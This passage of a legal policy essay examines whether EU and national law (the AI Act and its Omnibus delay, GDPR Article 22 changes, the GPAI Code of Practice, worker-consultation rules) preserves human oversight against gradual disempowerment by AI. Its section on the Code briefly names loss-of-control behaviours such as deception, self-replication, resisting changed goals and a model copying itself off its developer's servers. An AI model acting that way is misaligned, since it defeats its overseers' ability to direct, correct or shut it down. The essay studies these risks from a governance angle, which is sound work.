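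Suppose two banks each grant half of the small-loan applications they receive and earn €100 on each loan before the cost of deciding. One bank pays people €20 to decide each application, and the other pays €0.50 for a machine to do it. The first spends €40 per loan granted and keeps €60, while the second spends €1 and keeps €99. The second bank can cut its price by €35 a loan and still earn more per loan than the first. Many borrowers will move to it, so lending decisions can shift from people to machines even if nobody at either bank wants that.

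A law is the usual answer to a race like this, because if both banks must employ people, neither gains by dropping them. Taken alone, the argument about competition therefore applies much more to voluntary oversight than to compulsory oversight. But it still applies to compulsory oversight if the law doesn't specify how much is enough. The AI Act sets no minimum time for a review, so a bank whose staff read every file has to compete with one whose staff spend nine seconds on each, and both may claim to comply.

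The threat to the law itself comes from lobbying. Firms can pay for it with what they gain by replacing people, and looser rules then let them gain more. Kulveit and colleagues also describe anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop acquiring a skill because they expect machines to take it over. This would make a legal duty of human oversight more expensive to meet every year. If few young people train as loan officers, competent reviewers become scarce, and banks can truthfully argue that they cannot find them.

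Kulveit and colleagues argue this but do not test it on data about firms. Their remark that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum" is also too strong for Europe, where the GDPR has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Strict oversight might even attract customers. A recital in the Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026) describes Europe's digital rules as a possible source of competitive advantage for businesses that follow them. That is plausible for qualities that customers can see, but a borrower cannot see how long anyone spent looking at her file.

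In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR, which provides some evidence of how European legislators respond when rules become costly.

### Sixteen more months for the AI Act

The oversight duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had suggested a delay of up to 16 months, according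 to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*, and the legislators adopted the full 16 months for Annex III.

The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Omnibus's aims as greater legal certainty and more uniform application across the single market. Supporters had a fair point about readiness, because in August the standard on human oversight was still a draft and the Commission had published its draft guidelines on classification more than three months late. A bank that had to comply that month would have had to guess how many reviewers it needed, and might have had to redesign everything once the standard appeared. Large banks can absorb such a mistake more easily than small lenders.

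Critics can reply that the Commission helped to cause the delay it then asked legislators to grant. The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because if an unfinished standard justifies postponing a duty, companies whose experts help to write the standard have less reason to hurry. In Clubic's interview *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 organisations, argues that the Commission never showed that the problems it wants to solve come from the laws and not from weak enforcement. Her argument concerns the whole package of changes and is less convincing for the AI Act's oversight duties, which could not be enforced because they had not begun.

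Some effects of the postponement will last beyond 2027. Article 111 of the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply eventually. A bank that installs its model in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run it for years without the Act's oversight duties, and may let its loan officers go in the meantime.

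On the other hand, the legislators kept the wording of both oversight duties and set fixed dates, so the duties will begin without another vote. They also postponed some duties less than others. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that the duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form still applied to new systems from August 2026, while existing ones got four more months. The law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which the consumer organisation BEUC welcomed in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*. Legislators who only wanted to please AI companies had no reason to add this ban. But it protects people who can show exactly what someone did to them, which nobody can do when a bank slowly loses its lending expertise.

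The episode is only suggestive evidence for the hypothesis. No company had yet borne the running costs of these duties, so the legislators were responding to costs that companies expected. A rule does not look robust if legislators postpone it before it costs anything. But if they wait for a standard and then apply the rule, they will have delayed it by 16 months, which matters much less than abandoning it.

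### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The proposed change to the GDPR is more relevant here, because Article 22 is the only broad European rule that can require human judgement in private firms. The CJEU treats it as a prohibition with exceptions for contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

The Commission's version, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, would instead allow such a decision "only where" one of the same three conditions holds. AK Europa, the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. On the wording alone, that is not quite right, since "only where" still forbids everything outside the list. But the change might matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and would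 have less reason to do so with a list of permitted cases.

The bigger change was to the contract exception. The Commission wanted it to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, when a bank claims to need automation, a regulator can point to a smaller lender whose staff still decide. The proposed wording would rule out that reply. Since every bank has to decide on an application before it can sign a loan contract, almost any credit decision might then count as necessary. Insurers, landlords and employers could make the same argument.

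The package's supporters present it as an adjustment that makes the rules workable. According to the May draft's recitals, a "competitiveness challenge" calls for immediate changes, lower compliance costs and clearer rules, with the same level of data protection. In March, Germany asked for noticeable relief for small firms, start-ups, researchers and volunteers without lowering protection (*German comments*, 2026). The trade association AAVIT wants rules that are clear, feasible and consistent with each other, so that European companies can succeed abroad.

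There is also a good legal argument for the change to the contract exception. If "necessary" meant that no person could make the decision, the exception would cover almost nothing, because people made decisions about loans, jobs and insurance long before computers did. The legislators who wrote the exception in 2016 presumably meant it to have some use. The Commission's proposal also kept the paragraph that entitles people to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

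EDRi (2026) responded in a position paper that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. A bank that offers a review only on request would need few reviewers. Under the Commission's recital, a company with several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one. This safeguard is weak because it covers only the choice between automated solutions, not whether a person should decide.

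The package would also affect the right to an explanation. People use Article 15 of the GDPR to get one, and the Commission proposed that a company could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A farmers' union that asked its members to collect and compare their explanations to find out how a bank was treating farms would arguably have such a purpose. The May draft would instead require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as making a request solely to obtain compensation, which protects the farmers much better. But the draft's examples of abuse also include a request made with the deliberate intention of burdening public authorities, and a benefits office could try that argument against a coordinated campaign by claimants.

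### What the governments kept

On 10 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists their opposition to a new definition of personal data among its main points. The Council's first draft followed ten days later. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of several of the Commission's changes, including the one to the structure of Article 22.

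An explanatory note to the second draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) of 17 April, confirms this. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months and drafts its compromises, wrote that the new text "preserves the structure of the prohibition" and attributed this to demands from several delegations (national governments). The authorities' joint opinion may also have helped with Article 22, since the note credits it elsewhere, for example on sensitive data in AI systems, but on Article 22 the note credits the governments.

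The note also shows that the governments had not rejected everything, since recital 38 in the second draft still stated that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could take the decision. The May draft restores the opening words of the present article, a change that Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* noted in the matching recital, and keeps the passage on contracts. A court deciding what "necessary" means would probably look at that passage first.

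The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, and by The Brussels Times, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, cover personal data, research, AI, cookies and data breach reporting, but neither mentions automated decisions. The Council could have kept the May wording, returned to the present article, or reached some further compromise. The April and May drafts are therefore evidence of what governments wanted in the spring, but do not establish what they agreed in October.

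Another clause in the same package shows why that caution matters. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c to let companies rely on their legitimate interests when processing personal data to develop and operate AI. The April draft removed it, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the October position restores it as Article 88bis, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relies on the privacy organisation noyb. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that the position allows AI training on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object.

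The Presidency passed from Cyprus, which held it in the spring, to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. That change alone does not explain the position, because the Presidency needs other governments' support to get one through. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, while The Paypers counts Germany among the supporters. The German complaints that Rudl describes were mostly about cookies, so even the votes against were not clearly votes for stricter rules on automated decisions.

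### Repeal, delay and exceptions

Complaints about the Council offer some support for the view that the central rule held. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes the negotiations as a step in completely the wrong direction. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council had deleted two provisions its contributors had supported, on the definition of personal data and on who decides when the GDPR stops applying to pseudonymised data. Organised business had the support of the Commission's proposal, in a package whose declared purpose was competitiveness, but it did not get the Article 22 that the Commission had offered, at least in the drafts.

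This is good evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which powerful economic interests simply get the rules they want. The events better fit a weaker version, in which those interests influence dates and exceptions. Nobody in these negotiations proposed to abolish human oversight or delete Article 22, but changes to dates and exceptions attract less attention and can have much the same effect. If the passage on contracts survives, the GDPR could keep the prohibition word for word while most lenders, insurers and employers make their decisions under an exception to it.

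Other places show a similar mixture. The UK has replaced most of its ban with safeguards, and Colorado has replaced its AI Act with a narrower law. Canada's federal government amended its directive in 2025 but still requires more human involvement for systems with greater impact. These cases are not a fair sample, because rules that legislators leave alone get no news coverage.

The European changes also don't test the mechanism at full strength. Clubic's article sets them against a background of American pressure and of lobbying by technology companies that far exceeds what civil society groups can afford. The money for that lobbying probably came mostly from selling advertising, software and cloud services, not from replacing workers such as loan officers. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as companies earn more from doing without people and voters have less economic weight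 to oppose them with. If that is right, the rules were loosened while the pressure was still relatively weak, which makes the loosening more worrying and the Council's resistance less reassuring than they first appear.

The European Parliament has not yet taken a position on the GDPR changes, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them. The Paypers, again citing noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser rules, the centre-left wants to keep the current rules, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Once Parliament has a position, it must still agree on a common text with the Council.

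The CJEU could review a looser Article 22, and it has struck down EU laws on data protection grounds before. But a challenge would be harder than in those cases, because the EU Charter protects personal data in general terms and does not mention automated decisions. The court would have to find that the remaining safeguards were too weak to protect the individual.

The postponed duties are due to apply on 2 December 2027, which will be a better test of the AI Act than the postponement was. By then the standard on human oversight should exist, and companies will have had more than three years since the Act became law. If legislators postpone the duties again, lack of readiness will be a much weaker explanation.

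## Whether other law covers what these rules leave out

The oversight duties due in December 2027 will apply to one AI system at a time, and each right to an explanation belongs to one person. Other rules might still protect collective control. Some address risks to society as a whole, some reserve certain decisions for people, and some give workers collective rights. None of them mentions structural disempowerment, so any judgement about their aim, trigger, necessity and cost is an inference from what they require.

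### Systemic risk and the most capable models

The AI Act comes closest to addressing a collective harm in its chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that other firms build into their products. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to interests that include fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale. The examples in Recital 110 include negative effects on democratic processes and economic security.

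This does better than Article 14 on aim, since a public that has lost its say over credit fits fairly easily within "the society as a whole". It also does well on trigger, because providers must assess and reduce systemic risks even if nobody complains, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, does not need a victim to act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that this summer's amendments let the AI Office demand information, run evaluations and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

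However, the duties apply to very few companies and do not cover a bank that trains its own scoring model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations. Drafters of the rules' code of practice wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

What counts as a high-impact capability also changes as the technology improves, because the capability must match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that can do a loan officer's job might qualify in the year it appears. Five years later, when cheap, ordinary models can do the same job and most banks are buying them, the capability will no longer count as high-impact. The Act addresses dangers that arrive with the newest models, but the disempowerment hypothesis concerns what happens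 as older capabilities spread.

### How the Code of Practice defines loss of control

Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety chapter. The Code is voluntary, but providers that don't follow it must show compliance another way. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

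The Code defines the last of these as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition does not clearly cover the country where nobody sets lending policy, because every bank there can still direct, modify and shut down its models. A lawyer could argue that people cannot "reliably" shut down a model when all lending would stop without it, and one of the Code's recitals calls for interpretation according to purpose. But the causes listed after the definition, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals, are all things a model might do, and a bank can depend on a model that does none of them.

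The Code's choice is common. Chin and colleagues review the literature and find that most writers define loss of control as a failure to constrain or oversee AI itself, as do the safety policies of companies such as Meta. Some researchers define it more broadly. For example, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, count gradual disempowerment among the pathways to loss of control, alongside a model copying itself off its developer's servers.

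The Code's open list could still cover a gradual loss. Signatories must look for risks beyond the four named ones, and the examples they have to consider include risks to economic security and democratic processes and risks from "concentration of power". They then check each risk they find against a set of characteristics. Structural disempowerment has several of these, because it would grow with the reach of the models, set off further losses and be hard to reverse. It would not happen quickly or be triggered by a small group of actors, but those are only contributing characteristics, so their absence would not rule it out. The main obstacle is again that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which is one of the essential characteristics.

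If a conscientious provider identified the risk anyway, it would have to estimate how much its own model added, and it could truthfully say that banks would otherwise buy from a competitor. Its evaluations would measure what the model can do, which reveals little about how many loan officers banks will keep. The provider would also set the criteria for whether the risk was acceptable, while earning its money from the customers who replace their staff.

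Two further parts of the Code suit sudden dangers much better than slow ones. Signatories must report serious incidents within set periods, such as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death, but a change that takes fifteen years has no specific day on which such a period could start. The Code also relaxes some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model no more capable than one already found acceptable. This is reasonable for weapons, since a second model that cannot help to build one adds little danger, but dependence on AI can grow through wider use of the same capabilities.

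The systemic-risk rules do nothing to keep people necessary, since a provider can comply with all of them while its customers replace people with AI. Adding gradual loss of human capacity as a fifth named risk would at least require the leading developers to study it and report to the AI Office. They have data on how businesses use their models that no government has, so the studies might be useful even if the developers never acted on them.

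### Impact assessments before first use

Article 27 of the AI Act applies to organisations that use AI rather than those that build it. It will require the claims office to assess its system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, and a bank to do the same before using AI to score borrowers. Operators of critical infrastructure are exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system, which people and groups it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs.

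An ambitious office could read "groups" to include all the citizens who might one day want to change its policy. But the stated aim in the European Commission's *Recital 96* is to identify risks to the rights of those likely to be affected, and most offices will write about refused claimants. Under the same recital, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, so consultation is optional.

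The duty applies to the first use of a system, but the office might start with 80 officials checking the system's proposals and cut them to 21 over three years as confidence grew. Article 27 covers this, perhaps by accident, because a deployer must update the assessment when it considers that any of the listed elements, including the description of human oversight, has changed. An office that had written down its 80 officials would therefore have to record the cut, which would leave written evidence of the kind of loss the hypothesis predicts. An office that had written only "trained staff will review the proposals" would not have to update its description.

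The Digital Omnibus on AI kept these assessments but loosened them. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, a summary for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, refers to "greater allowances". EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) credits the legislators with resisting pressure to weaken or remove the assessments, but warns that deployers may now refer to the assessment they already make under data protection law, which could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. Attention to effects on the public as a whole would probably be lost first. Article 27 may well survive when costs rise, but mostly because it costs little to follow. An organisation that has assessed the system and notified the authority can use it with as few people as it likes.

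### A treaty on AI and democracy

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a treaty with a more suitable aim. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Article 5(2), which the Council's *Relevant human rights and principles* quotes, obliges each party to adopt or maintain measures that "seek to protect its democratic processes" in connection with AI, including people's fair access to public debate. Another paragraph covers the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions. A parliament that can still vote but no longer understands the systems it legislates about is arguably less effective, even if no individual has been wronged.

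The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

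Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, explains the delay using the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, and governments gain some reputation by signing it, but the institutions that would make it work are not yet operating. Signatories are still legally required to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties would interpret it and follow its implementation, but could not impose sanctions.

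Inside the EU, the convention may also rely on the rules it is supposed to supplement. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, though other EU law might contribute. Norway simply declared that it would apply the principles to private actors. The AI Act addresses democratic processes mainly by listing systems meant to influence votes as high-risk. In the wording given by Springlex, this entry leaves out tools whose output voters never see, such as software that organises a campaign. It also doesn't cover a bank's allocation model.

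The convention could help indirectly, because the CJEU interprets EU legislation, where it can, consistently with treaties that the EU has concluded. A binding treaty on AI and democratic institutions would strengthen the argument that the "fundamental rights" in Article 14 include democracy. The gain would be modest, because the convention's phrase "seek to protect" requires effort rather than a result, and a government could probably show effort with measures against election disinformation alone.

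### Decisions reserved for people

An institution can carry out all of these assessments and still stop needing people, but if a decision is reserved for a human, the institution needs at least one person.

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, for example, an authority may issue an individual decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room for the official's own judgement on an open legal term). Software could therefore pay a farmer a fixed sum per hectare if a law allowed it, but a person has to decide whether a struggling farm deserves emergency support if the law leaves that to the official's discretion.

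Such a rule applies to a kind of decision and makes no exception for accuracy, so it holds even where the machine is better. An authority in Germany cannot avoid section 35a by proving that its software judges hardship more fairly than its officials do. On necessity, section 35a is therefore much stronger than the AI Act. Colorado's duty of human review, by contrast, weakens as people become relatively expensive.

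Section 35a still has large gaps. An official who approves a proposal with one click has arguably taken the decision, and section 35a sets no standard for how much thought that requires. Tax and social security, where most mass decisions are made, have their own rules, which permit full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The German equivalent of the claims office would largely fall under those rules. Section 35a also concerns decisions in individual cases, so it does not cover the model that calculates how much support each region should get. And a parliament that wants to automate can remove the discretion, for example by replacing "hardship" with a points table. Adopting the table would be explicit alignment, since elected members would have to decide what hardship means, but the state would then need fewer people able to recognise hardship that the table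 had missed.

Spain has a broader doctrine with weaker support in statute. A 2015 law on the public sector allows automated administrative action if the authority first names the bodies responsible for programming, supervising and auditing the system and for handling appeals. It does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. Juli Ponce Solé, an administrative lawyer at the University of Barcelona, and others have argued for a *reserva de humanidad*, a set of functions reserved for humans, mainly those involving discretion. Catalan law comes closer to this proposal because it limits automation to acts that can follow objective criteria and parameters.

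Ponce's main reason is that discretion calls for empathy and a real weighing of the person's circumstances, which machines lack. That is a strong reason today, but a government could drop the doctrine once enough people believed that software weighed their circumstances well. The disempowerment hypothesis gives a different reason, which better machines would not weaken. If the point is to keep the state in need of people, the doctrine matters most when machines are good enough to replace them.

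EU law leaves most of these gaps to national legislators. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* points out that the Act addresses neither the legal basis for automated administrative decisions nor the use of AI for discretionary ones. For courts, *Recital 61* states that AI may support judges but not replace them, because "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". But that is only a recital, and the high-risk entry for courts regulates AI that helps judges without forbidding it. In an example from the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that searches earlier cases and suggests text for the final decision is high-risk, so courts may use it under the usual conditions. A judge who routinely signs the suggested text still formally makes the decision.

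Constitutions give judges firmer protection. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to the judges, and changing that would take two-thirds majorities in both chambers of parliament, if it is possible at all. Of the rules discussed here, this one seems the most likely to last once following it becomes expensive.

### What a reservation costs

The obvious objection is that people would get worse and slower decisions, and someone wrongly refused a benefit has little reason to care that a human made the mistake. In the article that traced the turn towards a right to a human decision, Huq ended by preferring a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

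Suppose the claims office's officials would get 4 per cent of claims wrong and its system 2 per cent. Reserving all 1,000,000 decisions for people would then cause 20,000 more wrong decisions a year, and the office would need 208 staff instead of 21. The people wrongly refused would suffer identifiable harm for the sake of an invisible benefit shared by everyone. A legislator who thought structural disempowerment unlikely would be right to reject such a rule.

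Reserving only some of the claims for officials would take far fewer staff and cause far fewer mistakes. If officials decided a random tenth of the claims by the old method, the office would need another 21 people and make about 2,000 additional mistakes. It could reduce the mistakes by letting the system check each claim after the official had decided it. If that led officials to correct half their errors, they would be as accurate as the system, and the office would need only the extra time and salaries. It would have 42 people keeping up their skill at deciding claims instead of 21. If each could train two others a year, the office could regain its old size in the second year instead of the third.

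This is cheap insurance, but it does more to preserve the ability to take work back than to keep the office dependent on its officials. The office could dismiss the extra officials and still pay every claim on time, so they would have little leverage except through the law that protects them.

EU financial law already has a rule similar to the handover test that the AI Act lacks. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that buys in technology for a critical or important function must plan how to move the service to another supplier or take it back in-house. This would often apply to a lending model. But the rule is meant to deal with the failure of a supplier, and a bank can satisfy it by arranging to buy another company's model. If legislators also required the bank to show that its own staff could handle some of the lending, the rule would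 become a handover test, and it would be part of a regime that banks already follow.

### What workers can demand together

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It is one of the few laws that require private companies to reserve certain decisions for humans. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally detrimental.

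This requires little human work. If a delivery company with 20,000 couriers closes 3,000 accounts a year and a manager spends half an hour on each, the work takes 1,500 hours a year, less than one full-time post. Software can still assign millions of deliveries, and the platform must explain or review those decisions only when a worker asks.

The directive's collective provisions are more original. A platform must give workers' representatives comprehensive information about how its automated systems work, even if no worker has complained. It must consult them before introducing or substantially changing these systems. At least every two years it must evaluate, with their involvement, how the systems' decisions affect the people who work for it. Representatives may bring in an expert of their choice, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned. The people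 who oversee the systems must have the authority to override the systems' decisions, and the directive, unlike the AI Act, protects overseers from dismissal for doing so.

The farmers would have to pool their separate explanations to discover that a bank had cut its farm lending, whereas couriers' representatives could see the equivalent pattern directly. The directive therefore does better than the GDPR on trigger. The representatives also have a lasting interest in using the directive, because their members' pay depends on the system.

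The directive protects only people whom an algorithm manages, so it has no one left to protect if the platform replaces them with delivery robots. A 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees covers part of that gap. It obliges larger employers to consult, with a view to reaching agreement, on decisions likely to cause substantial changes in the organisation of work. A bank that planned to hand lending to AI would normally have to consult its employees' representatives first. This directive covers only undertakings that carry out economic activities, so the claims office would probably be exempt. An employer that has consulted in good faith can also proceed without agreement.

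National law sometimes goes further. German works councils have a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so they can in effect block such systems until arbitration settles the dispute. But works councils represent current employees, and may accept automation in exchange for generous redundancy terms. If a bank automates its lending this way, loan officers who retire with good settlements have no reason to object that the country can no longer redirect its credit.

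Like the screenwriters' strike, all these rights depend on the employer still needing the workers. They are therefore most useful early on, when representatives could bargain for practices that maintain workers' skills, such as having staff decide a share of cases unaided.

### Review before adoption

Several scholars would place the decisive check before an institution starts using AI, when it is still easy to refuse. Instead of relying on individual overseers, Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, with empirical evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. A democratic body would then have to review and approve that justification. Before buying the system, the claims office would need to show how many planted errors its officials catch in two minutes per claim. Canada's Treasury Board already approves federal systems at the highest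 impact level, though its directive does not require this evidence.

Smuha's proposal for assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring and access to court would address some of the same issues and continue after adoption. Johann Laux, who co-wrote the analysis of automation bias in the AI Act, argued in an earlier article for applying "institutionalised distrust" to the people who oversee AI. By this he means that democracies expect officials to fail sometimes, so they limit officials' terms, divide their powers, make them give reasons and let courts review them. Under these principles, a panel whose members serve fixed terms and publish their reasons might oversee a bank's lending models.

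| Test | Green: justification and approval | Smuha: public oversight | Laux: institutional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Unsuitable public algorithms, and the false reassurance that human oversight can give | Harm to interests that everyone shares, such as the rule of law | Overseers who lack competence or have bad incentives |
| Trigger | A public agency's plan to adopt an algorithm | A planned system, then continuing monitoring; anyone could sue over a missing assessment | The appointment and daily work of overseers |
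| Necessity | None by default, though the approving body could set a minimum of trained staff as a condition | None by default, but monitoring could reveal falling human capacity | Some, since panels and rotating terms require more people who know the work |
| Cost | Strong before adoption, weak once the agency depends on the system | Assessments are cheap; the monitoring body needs secure funding | Extra staff for every system, so an obvious target for savings |

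Green's approval is the only one of the three that gives the public's representatives a veto, so it is an exercise of collective control as well as a protection for it. It applies only to government, but legislators might extend it by following banking law. An EU bank already needs its supervisor's permission before it uses internal models to calculate how much capital it must hold. Supervisors grant that permission on condition that the models also play an essential part in approving loans, so that banks take their own risk estimates seriously. The existing review therefore pushes banks towards relying on models. A supervisor with a different mandate could use the same procedure to ask who could still lend without them.

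Approval before adoption has a weakness that Green's examples do not show, because he is concerned with bad algorithms. The system in the claims office is good. A council or parliamentary committee would weigh 187 salaries saved each year and faster payments against a loss of expertise that might matter in a decade, and approving the system would usually be sensible. Committees across the country could each reach the same conclusion, and none of them would be responsible for the national total. Smuha's monitoring body could publish that total, but it would need a further power to stop the next office from going ahead, and she did not model that power on any existing environmental agency.
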